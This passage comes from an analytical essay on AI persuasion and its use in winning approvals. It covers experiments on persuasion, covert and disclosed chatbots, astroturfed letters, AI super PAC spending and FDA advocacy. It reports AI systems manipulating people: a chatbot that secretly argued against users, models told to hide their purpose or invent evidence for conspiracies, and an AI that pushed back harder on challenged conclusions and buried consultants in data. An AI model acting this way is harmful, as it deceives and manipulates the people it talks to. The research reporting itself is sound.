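Choosing replies this way made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A company with a stake in an approval would therefore not need the best AI available, or permission from the firm that makes it.

The researchers attribute AI's persuasiveness to the number of checkable claims it makes. Across their experiments, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Lin and colleagues similarly found that their chatbots were far less persuasive when prevented from using facts.

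The debater experiments provide the strongest test of this explanation because the researchers deliberately changed how much AI wrote. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made some of the AI models write replies of about 55 words and wait 92 seconds before sending them, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants also rated the slower AI much lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, but only somewhat lower on how well it understood them.

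Volume explains AI's lead over human typists well, but it is a less reliable guide to what will make a given model more persuasive. Chen and colleagues gave their models the same instruction to use facts. In their second experiment, the instruction increased the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 but cut GPT-5's almost in half, from 20.4 to 11.0 points. When they had an AI rate the transcripts, citing sources and numbers had no clear association with persuasion. Suggesting something concrete to do, such as calling a representative, had the strongest association, though a chatbot may suggest this more often to people who already agree.

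If volume is AI's main advantage, the size of that advantage depends on how an approver receives the argument. A voter or potential trial volunteer who chats by text can receive 37 claims in 15 minutes. A speaker with three minutes at a public hearing can deliver far fewer, even if AI wrote the speech. A drug reviewer already has an application that took a large team months to prepare and contains far more claims than any chat, so producing claims quickly adds little. However, AI held to human speed still tied with coached debating champions, and a tie may be enough when a project needs thousands of separate approvals, for the cost reasons given in the previous section.

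### How little tailoring adds

Much of the public worry about AI persuasion concerns messages tailored to each person. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* explains that profiling people and writing a separate message for each used to be expensive, and that language models remove most of the expense. It also mentions the main doubt, that tailoring only helps if different people respond differently to the same message, and some earlier research disputes that they do.

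The evidence so far suggests that tailoring messages to individuals adds little persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried giving the model each participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, training models on personal data such as age, gender and party, and using a predictor with the same data to choose replies. These methods added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Their result on interaction conflicts with Hackenburg and Tappin's much larger British study, but the two studies roughly agree on tailoring.

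Tailoring may still matter for two reasons. First, any conversation is somewhat tailored, because the chatbot answers the objections the person raises. This may be part of why conversation persuades better than a written message, and the experiments tested only what personal data adds to it. Second, the experiments paired strangers for a few minutes. Barnes's companion, which has known someone for months and become a friend, would tailor in a very different way, and the experiments give little indication of how well that would work.

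A short chat may be more persuasive if it uses a volunteer's medical history or a planning officer's past decisions than if it uses their age and party. But a company hoping to speed up approval today would gain more from a better-trained model than from a file on each approver.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The methods that made chatbots more persuasive usually made them less accurate. In the *Levers* experiments, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate overall. When the researchers told the spring 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. They estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, but that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

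David Rand, who worked on both this study and the one on voters, told Science News that the pattern arises because a chatbot with a quota of facts will eventually "run out of good ones". The inaccuracy seems to be a side effect rather than the cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make information up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive.

That is only partly reassuring, because in the debater experiments the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether the other person thought they had been lied to. Regulators can check a claim against trial data, and applicants risk penalties for false statements. A resident who chats with a campaign's AI the evening before a vote has much less protection.

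*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested how far AI could push people towards false beliefs. The researchers asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had an AI argue for it or against it. There was no control group, since earlier work had found almost no change among people who talked about something unrelated. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o changed belief by about as much in each direction.

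The researchers then told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It remained effective at arguing against conspiracies, but when it argued for them, belief rose by only 4.6 points, about two thirds less than before. Part of this drop came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. An AI using mostly true statements could still mislead people by leaving out context. Whether this counts as manipulation is a separate question about consent.

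Safeguards varied widely between more recent models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the conspiracies by 16 to 23 points when told to and allowed to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracies instead, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers therefore have some control over how easily a campaign can use their models to mislead, but a campaign can choose a model with weaker safeguards.

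The effect was also reversible. In the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy then talked to a second AI that corrected the false claims, and their belief fell to about six points below its original level. Residents in a contested planning case may hear such corrections from the project's opponents, but a trial volunteer may never hear one.

### From agreeing to signing

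People usually give approval by doing something, such as signing a form or casting a vote, and a change of opinion does not always lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI models asked 14,779 British adults to sign one of eight real petitions. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a neutral chat, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

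The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Telling the model to give facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting people to sign, although it still added 16.2 points. The best strategy for getting signatures let the model combine all the techniques and added 23.7 points. Helping people plan how they would act and building up from small commitments each added more than 20. The researchers found no sign of a strong link between a method's effects on opinions and on actions, but comparing only eight strategies, or 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, could easily miss a weak one.

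The conversations mostly changed the opinions of people who did not support the petition at the start, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. If recruitment for clinical trials worked the same way, AI could shorten the approval stage without changing many minds, by getting people to sign up who were willing but would otherwise have put it off.

In the earlier example of a trial that has to invite 100,000 people to find 10,000 volunteers, adding the smaller petition effect of 12.8 percentage points would raise the share who agree to 22.8 percent and cut the number of invitations to about 44,000. The effect on trial enrollment would almost certainly be smaller, because joining a trial can mean years of appointments and a risk to one's health, while the researchers caution that signing a petition takes little effort.

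How long the effect lasts matters more for some approvals than for others. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the debater and canvasser experiments in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months.

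A volunteer who signs at the end of the conversation gives permission before the persuasive effect fades, though they may later withdraw, and have plenty of time to do so if the trial runs for years. A referendum campaign would have to reach people shortly before the vote or keep talking to them. Lasting majority support is the hardest kind of approval to win with a single conversation. Researchers have not yet established whether repeated conversations make the effect last or add up.

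### When people know who is arguing

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether this protects people from being persuaded. They had 1,500 British adults each talk briefly about one of 60 policies with a chatbot that was supposedly working for a campaign. Without a label, the chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points. A prominent label identifying it as AI made little difference, with a shift of 13.1 points. When the label also said that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and quoted its instructions, including one to hide its purpose, the shift was 6.3 points.

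The plain label probably failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98 percent of every group knew they had talked to a chatbot. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a similar benefit from warning people before the chat. But knowing the AI's purpose does not remove the effect entirely. Lin and colleagues' voters knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

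Officials already have some of this protection, because they know what a company wants when they read its application. A patient who asks questions of a friendly "study assistant" may not realise that its job is to fill places in the trial. Backers also take a risk by hiding their purpose, since people who saw the chatbot's instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it.

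The same experiment hints at how fast AI persuasion is improving. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, on issues chosen because people were relatively persuadable on them. The model's 12.6-point effect was only slightly larger than the 11.8 points that the spring 2025 version of GPT-4o achieved in the *Levers* experiments. The two experiments differ in other ways, including conversation length, but they show no sign of persuasive ability rising as quickly as ability in mathematics or programming.

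### Officials and other expert approvers

The evidence is thinnest for the approvers who hold the most power over a single project. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes a 2020 field experiment in which researchers sent American legislators advocacy letters on six policy issues, some written by students and some by GPT-3, an early language model. Reply rates differed by only 2 percent overall, and not at all on three of the issues. Even in 2020, legislators' offices treated AI letters much like human ones, but the experiment counted replies and did not measure whether either kind changed a legislator's mind.

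The experiment closest to an approval decision had 228 experienced evaluators judge entries to an innovation competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some also saw its written reasons. According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the research by the company Okoone, the reasons could make a recommendation more persuasive without making the evaluators' decisions more accurate.

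Checking the AI's work may not solve this. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 Boston Consulting Group consultants who used an AI for business analysis. When they challenged its conclusions, it argued harder instead of reconsidering. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that it also sent them large amounts of data they had not asked for, which could overwhelm them and lead them to override their own judgement. An official who uses a chatbot to review an application could run into the same problem.

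Expertise seems to help people resist AI persuasion a little. In the debater experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Costello and colleagues found that more educated people were modestly harder to persuade, as were frequent users of AI, while people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. But even the knowledgeable participants were members of the public, deciding alone and within minutes. A drug reviewer works with colleagues over months and has to justify the decision against written criteria, so the same shift in an official's first impression may affect the final decision much less.

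## Why persuasion outside experiments has been weaker

Researchers paid nearly all the participants in these experiments to listen to a persuader. Campaigns rarely get that much attention, because people delete their messages, skip their advertisements and close the door on their canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that AI can beat champion debaters in a text conversation, but there is little sign that it changed many votes in the American midterm elections of November 2026. In an eight-week trial, a chatbot that quietly argued with its users barely changed their opinions.

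### The cost of getting someone to listen

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. People have to *receive* a message before they can *accept* it, and most experiments on AI measure only acceptance. If *r* is the share of a target group who receive the message, and *a* is the average change of opinion among them, the change across the whole group is

$$\text{group shift} = r \times a$$

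An experiment that pays people to talk to a chatbot sets *r* close to 1. Suppose the conversation shifts opinion by 10 points. Average opinion in a town would shift by 10 points if every resident had the conversation, but by only 0.1 if one in a hundred did.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* tries to measure *r*. The researchers bought advertisements from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that invited people to talk to a chatbot. When the advertisement offered $1 for a conversation, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw it (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. The researchers also ran an advertisement without the payment and calculated the price of conversations with people on a commercial survey panel.

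| How the campaign reaches people | Cost per conversation or view | Estimated cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement, $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 |
| Ordinary video advertisement | $0.05 | $100 |

The AI cost about five cents per conversation, and almost all the remaining cost was for finding people to talk to it. To convert the cost per conversation into a cost per persuaded voter, the researchers divided it by 0.05, because support for the policy in one of their experiments was still about five percentage points higher a month after the persuasion.

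The apparent advantage of chatbots over ordinary advertising depends on how much of an advertisement's experimental effect is assumed to survive in real life. People in an experiment have to watch a video carefully, which people at home do not, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals to estimate how much would remain. The median answer was 14 percent and the lowest was 1 percent. The researchers used the lowest, which cuts the advertisement's effect from five points to 0.05 points and gives the cost of $100. With the median, the cost would be about $7, and the chatbots would be seven to ten times as expensive as the advertisement. The researchers made no such reduction for the chatbots, although people on the survey panel seemed more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than those who came through Meta, so their estimate for AI is closer to a best case than to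 a forecast.

The estimate dates from early 2025, and the newer models that Chen and colleagues tested were about one and a half times as persuasive on the same immigration policy. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by about a third, to between $32 and $49. But a more persuasive model does not make more people start a conversation with it.

The shortage of willing listeners also limits how large such a campaign can become. The survey panel had about 110,000 active American users, and talking to all of them would persuade an estimated 5,500 voters. Showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million people, about half of American adults, would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and persuade about 57,000 voters, fewer than one for every 2,000 people who saw it.

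### A chatbot that argued for eight weeks

A campaign could avoid the cost of recruitment if its arguments reached people through a chatbot they already used. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested a version of this by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks with a custom chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

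Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 moves someone from the middle of the group to ahead of about 64 percent of it, and a shift of 0.034 moves them ahead of about 51 percent. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the hidden persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

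Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The trial is the most direct evidence so far on this question, and it suggests that slipping arguments into everyday use is not a promising way to win approval. It is also relevant to the trusted assistant that Barnes described in 2021, although that kind of trust may take longer than eight weeks to build.

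The comparison does not show why the hidden persuasion had so little effect. The topic may have come up too rarely, the chatbot may have argued less convincingly because it had to be subtle, or early effects may have faded before the study ended. If the topic came up too rarely, the result may not apply to a local dispute. People seldom ask a chatbot about economic policy, but residents of a town about to vote on a reactor might ask about the reactor every week.

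The chatbot also had a harder task than many campaigns do, because it always argued against what the person already thought. A company that needs volunteers or voters to turn up could instead use a chatbot to encourage people who already agree, which Kalla's trial did not test. In the petition experiments, such people supplied most of the extra signatures.

### AI in the 2026 midterm campaigns

Some candidates in the 2026 midterms used AI to hold text conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used it because it let his small campaign hear from more people. The campaigns give a language model approved material and instructions on how to talk to voters. The model can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what people care about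 and sometimes trying to change their minds.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli 2026) cites one campaign's report that only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbots, and that 10 to 20 percent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At that rate, texting 100,000 voters would produce about 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 long conversations. Even if every reply led to a conversation as effective as the open conversation in Kalla's trial, the campaign would gain about 360 supporters, or 0.36 percent of the voters it texted.

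The same arithmetic applies to recruiting for a clinical trial. The earlier estimate that a chatbot could cut the invitations needed from 100,000 to about 44,000 assumed that everyone invited would talk to it. If only 1.7 percent did, the trial would still need about 98,000 invitations.

Most of the AI money in the midterms paid for ordinary one-way advertisements that AI helped to make. Tadepalli reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90 percent of this spending and lost heavily. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had changed many minds, Republicans would have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This makes a very large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one, because polls miss for many reasons and the advertisements could have saved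 Republicans a point in an election they were losing anyway.

Covert campaigns have done no better. In 2024 OpenAI reported on five influence operations that had used its models. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, and many used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These operations used older models, and OpenAI can only report the operations it catches, so it may have missed the most successful ones.

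*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) attributes results like these to a shortage of attention. Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli adds that participants in experiments have volunteered to read long, dense messages, probably do not hold their opinions very strongly, and trust the AI by default. A persuader on social media or at the front door has none of these advantages.

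The laboratory evidence fits this explanation well. AI outperformed human debaters largely because it wrote more, and writing more does little to persuade someone who stops reading after the first line.

But attention is scarce mainly when the approver is a member of the public with no reason to listen, so its scarcity protects a town from AI persuasion better than it protects a trial volunteer. An official has to read the application, and a patient in a clinic is already waiting for someone to explain the trial. If the clinic gives that patient a chatbot, *r* goes back to nearly 1, and the laboratory results become a much better guide to the chatbot's effect.

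### Ways around the shortage of attention

People increasingly choose to talk to AI without any campaign asking them to. Six of the leading chatbots had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025, and use has grown since. People also seem less guarded with AI than with each other. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with an AI that argued against their initial view. Some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many participants thought an AI's position was fixed in advance, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

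A campaign does not have to win the attention of a resident who asks a chatbot whether a planned reactor is safe. But the company that runs the chatbot controls the answer, and most companies seeking approval do not run one. Those that do include AI developers, which need permission for data centres and have an interest in how governments regulate AI.

Such a company would have to decide whether to disclose its chatbot's purpose. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosure roughly halved the chatbot's effect, and they estimate a larger drop, of 8.6 points, among participants who could remember the disclosure afterwards. Hiding the purpose avoids that loss, but the chatbot in Kalla's trial had little effect even with its purpose hidden.

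Another reply is that small effects could accumulate. Suppose that a person has one conversation a month, that each adds *a* points, and that a share *k* of the total survives until the next. After many months the shift approaches

$$\frac{a}{1-k}$$

If *a* is 10 points and *k* is 0.4, about the share of the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found remaining after a month, the total shift is 10 points after one monthly conversation, 14 after two and 15.6 after three, and it never exceeds 16.7. Monthly conversations would therefore do more to maintain a shift in opinion than to increase it, and the campaign would have to win the person's attention again every month. If *k* were 0.8, the limit would rise to 50 points. In Kalla's trial, hidden persuasion had eight weeks to accumulate and little did, but the trial did not include repeated open conversations.

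Small shifts can also decide close votes. Suppose half the voters in a town use a chatbot whose owner wants a project approved, and it moves 1 in 100 of them, as in Kalla's trial. The owner gains 0.5 percent of the vote, enough to turn a defeat by 49.6 to 50.4 into a narrow win, and few people would notice the influence. However, an effect that small is hard to distinguish from zero even with 3,160 participants, and it can change the outcome only where the public is already almost evenly divided.

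### Two rival networks of AI donors

AI companies and their investors also tried to win political support for their industry in a more traditional way, by spending on elections. Most of this spending went through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the super PAC network Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. Public First, which has backing from Anthropic, launched some months later to oppose Leading the Future and wants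 stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the strategy to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. The strategy is to raise a very large fund, spend it against candidates who want regulation, and reward allies in both parties. This may also influence legislators who are never attacked, because they can see what happened to those who were. Election results would not reveal that influence, or any private lobbying of officials.

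The largest fight was over the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in June 2026. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

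Bores, Leading the Future's main target, lost to Lasher even though the group was outspent. But Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation. The result does not show that the spending against Bores worked better than the spending for him, since voters had many other reasons to choose between two Democrats.

After the primaries the industry became more cautious. Sledge found that, by late October, only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on that election, mostly on safe seats. The competitive race it spent the most on was for the Senate in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive,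 Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Published totals for this spending range from about $50 million to well over $200 million, mainly because they count different things. The widely quoted figure of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. *Election results*, White's election-night page, gives much larger sums because it combines AI and cryptocurrency money.

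| Amount | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $21.3 million | Both AI networks, the Bores primary alone | Sledge, 29 October |
| $50.7 million | Both AI networks, all their primaries | Sledge, 29 October |
| $79 million | AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats, whole election cycle | Stan, 5 November |
| $112 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs, general election | White, 3 November |
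| $133.8 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs, earlier primaries for 88 seats | White, 3 November |
| At least $187 million | Campaign advertisements made with AI | Tadepalli, 17 November |

Some differences between the figures remain. Stan's two figures for the Bores race total about $23 million, slightly more than Sledge's total, probably because the counts include different allied groups. The $4.8 million in South Carolina is also more than 5 percent of $79 million. Some of it may have arrived after Sledge's count, or the independent ratings Sledge used may not have listed the race as contested. Leading the Future went from around $100 million to just over $20 million, which seems to leave nothing in the $79 million for its rival. But the $79 million covers only seats in Congress, so it would leave out state races and running costs.

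Counting victories is a poor way to judge what the money achieved. The donors got the result they wanted in 80 of the 88 seats for which White lists primary spending, but a group that mostly backs likely winners will have a high success rate even if its money changes nothing. In the general election, most Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races lost, but Republicans did badly that night for many reasons, so those losses don't show that the money was ineffective.

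The two networks also spent much of their money opposing each other, so even their total spending is weak evidence of what a united industry could buy. The contest formula from the argument about opponents fits the Bores race poorly. If only money mattered, it would have given Bores a 65 percent chance of winning.

The super PACs' record shows that money on this scale did not reliably buy political consent in contested races. It is only a slight test of AI persuasion, because the super PACs paid mostly for ordinary advertising. A network with $100 million could have bought tens of millions of AI conversations at the prices that *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* reported, if it had found enough people willing to talk.

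### The votes on data centres

On the day of the midterms, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures affecting data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. They voted against data centres in all but one, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*.

The measures covered in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) varied in strength. Ohio held 21 of them. Four Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five approved outright bans. Illinois held seven, including moratoriums, restrictions and advisory questions that only register an opinion. Nevada voters rejected a proposal to allow data centres in one area. A Wisconsin community now requires voters to approve any development that costs more than $450 million, so they can block large projects of any kind.

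The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects, including data centres. They shortened the approval stage without voting for any particular project.

The figure of 40 out of 41 overstates national opposition, because people put these questions on the ballot where a project has already angered their neighbours. But broader polls also found strong opposition. In an NBC News exit poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, and a Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new ones.

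*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64 percent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. After more than a year of heavy political spending, the industry did not have majority support.

Opposition on this scale would be hard to overcome even with very good persuasion. If a company could get every voter to have a conversation as effective as the open one in Kalla's trial, which moved 21 people in a hundred, opposition to a local data centre would fall from 76 percent to 55, and the company would still lose. The real effect would be far smaller because few people would accept the invitation. A campaign has better prospects with a proposal people have not yet heard of, such as the psychedelics measure in Massachusetts, than with one they already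 dislike.

The ballot results are weaker evidence about whether money or AI could have changed the outcome. The $79 million went to races for Congress, so it excludes whatever developers spent on these local votes, and the results do not show how many residents heard the case for a data centre.

Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 people, shows what can happen when a company persuades officials but not voters. Meta plans a $1 billion data centre there. After officials authorised the project, residents approved a ban and voted to remove the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it.

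Some states may now lengthen the approval stage. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after campaigning for a moratorium on data centres, although Abbott had told the state's environmental regulator in September to stop issuing permits. Her moratorium would last until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights, and the legislative session that could pass them ends in mid-2027. According to Stanciuc, Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 percent of planned US capacity.

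## Lobbying officials and manufacturing public support

In Piqua, Meta had to convince only a few officials before the town's voters intervened. *Lobbying*, the organised effort to influence officials or legislators, is often easier than winning over a whole public. On a 13-member board, a campaign needs only seven people for a majority. Few residents follow such a board's work from month to month, so a campaign aimed at it may meet less opposition than a public one. Members usually have to judge what residents want without an opinion poll, so they rely on letters, emails and the people who turn up at hearings.

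AI adds little to a large company's own meetings with such a board, but it can help convince the members that thousands of residents agree with the company. Someone used to have to find those residents and get them to write, and software now does much of this work. It can also send letters in the names of people who never agreed to them. This is a form of *astroturfing*, a paid campaign that imitates spontaneous support from ordinary people.

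### Why officials count letters

A letter can give an official new information, such as a history of flooding that the applicant left out. Because writing takes effort, a letter is also evidence that the sender cared enough to write. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, says in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that the system relies on "some friction, some effort, needed to demonstrate your opinion". He adds that AI can reduce that effort to zero, and then a mayor no longer knows what matters to people.

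A simple model shows how the information disappears. Suppose each of a town's 100,000 residents would give up some amount of time to oppose a plan, and writes if a letter takes less time than that. Most care a little and a few care a great deal, so that willingness follows an exponential distribution with an average of *m* minutes. If a letter takes *c* minutes, the share of residents who write is

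$$e^{-c/m}$$

| Time to write a letter | Letters if residents mind a little (*m* = 10) | Letters if residents mind twice as much (*m* = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | about 250 | about 5,000 |
| 1 minute | about 90,000 | about 95,000 |

The angrier town sends 20 times as many letters as the other when each letter takes an hour, a difference an official would easily notice, but only 5 percent more when each takes a minute. Real totals would be far lower because many residents would never hear of the plan, but the count would then depend mostly on who had heard of it.

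Hired campaigns make letters weaker evidence of public opposition. Suppose an official starts out thinking it equally likely that the public does or doesn't oppose a plan. In the past, a thousand letters arrived 80 percent of the time when the public was opposed and 10 percent of the time when it wasn't. An official who receives a thousand letters should then be 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89 percent, sure that the public is opposed. If anyone with a budget can now produce a thousand letters, they might arrive 90 percent of the time when the public is opposed and 80 percent of the time when it isn't. The official should then be only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53 percent, sure.

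An astroturfing campaign benefits from officials who still believe the 89 percent figure. Once they adjust, the campaign stops working, and sincere letters lose their influence too. This may already be happening. An opinion piece in The Critic says a commentator suggested disregarding the responses to a European Union consultation that touched on vaping prices, on the suspicion that bots had sent them. Journalists at a website that favours vaping as a safer substitute for smoking analysed the responses and found no sign of bots.

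Officials can discount letters that took little effort to write only if they can recognise them. In the 2020 experiment, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails, some written by students and others by AI, to some 7,000 state legislators. The two kinds received replies at nearly equal rates, which suggests that staff either could not spot the AI-written letters or did not mind them. Current models write much better than GPT-3, the model used in the experiment.

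### Campaigns for three contested drugs

Organised groups were campaigning to influence the FDA well before language models were widely used. The agency consults committees of outside experts on difficult decisions but doesn't have to follow their votes. It approved each of the drugs below after a campaign by patients, charities or the manufacturer. Two were *accelerated approvals*, which let a company sell a drug based on an early biological marker while it collects proof that patients benefit.

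| Drug and condition | Committee vote | Who campaigned | FDA decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flibanserin, for low sexual desire in women | 18 to 6 for approval with extra safety measures (June 2015) | Even the Score, a coalition with funding from the manufacturer, Sprout | Approval in August 2015, after refusals in 2010 and 2013 |
| Eteplirsen, for Duchenne muscular dystrophy | 7 to 6 against the evidence for accelerated approval (April 2016) | Families of boys with the disease | Accelerated approval in September 2016 |
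| Aducanumab, for Alzheimer's disease | 10 to 0, with one uncertain, against relying on the one favourable trial (November 2020) | The Alzheimer's Association in public, the manufacturer, Biogen, in private | Accelerated approval in June 2021 |

Even the Score accused the FDA of sexism, claiming that it had approved 26 drugs for men's sexual problems and none for women's. The agency rejected the comparison. Flibanserin's benefit was small, about half to one extra satisfying sexual encounter a month compared with a placebo. The evidence for this benefit had changed little since the refusals, so the campaign is a plausible cause of the reversal. But Sprout had also done new safety studies at the FDA's request, including one on driving the next morning, and the committee backed approval only with conditions. The campaign probably helped sway a close decision. It did less to create demand, as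 doctors wrote very few prescriptions after the launch.

The eteplirsen campaign was mostly sincere. About 50 people spoke at the committee's public hearing, many of them parents describing sons who could still walk. The main trial had only 12 boys, and in a later study the drug raised dystrophin, the muscle protein they lack, from about 0.16 to 0.44 percent of the normal level. The FDA's reviewers wanted to refuse it. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, overruled them, and the commissioner let her decision stand after a senior reviewer appealed. In her written reasons, she cited the protein and the flexibility the law allows for rare, fatal diseases. It is impossible to tell how much the parents influenced her and how much she already agreed with them, but the case shows that a campaign may need to convince only one person.

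Private contact with regulators seems to have mattered more than public advocacy in the approval of aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. Biogen stopped both main trials in 2019 because they looked likely to fail, then found on reanalysis that one of them showed a benefit at a high dose. A congressional inquiry later counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the company and the FDA in a single year, and criticised the two for jointly writing a briefing document for the FDA's advisory committee. The Alzheimer's Association, which took some money from Biogen, also pressed for approval. Three committee members resigned in protest when the FDA approved the drug. Despite the approval, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid for the drug only for people in trials, and Biogen gave it up in 2024.

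All three drugs are famous because the FDA approved them against the weight of the evidence, so they make advocacy seem to work more often than it does. In 2024, veterans' groups and dozens of members of Congress urged the agency to approve MDMA therapy for post-traumatic stress. The FDA's advisory committee voted 10 to 1 that the benefits did not outweigh the risks, and the FDA declined to approve it.

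*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 randomly chosen issues on which people were lobbying in Washington. On about six in ten, policy had not changed after four years. The side with more money won only slightly more often than the side with less. Money may matter more than this suggests, because existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying victories and because each side usually included both rich and poor allies. For the approval stage, the tendency of policy to stay the same matters more than the small advantage of money, because it hurts a company that needs a permit and helps one that wants to stop a new rule.

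### Fake comments before chatbots

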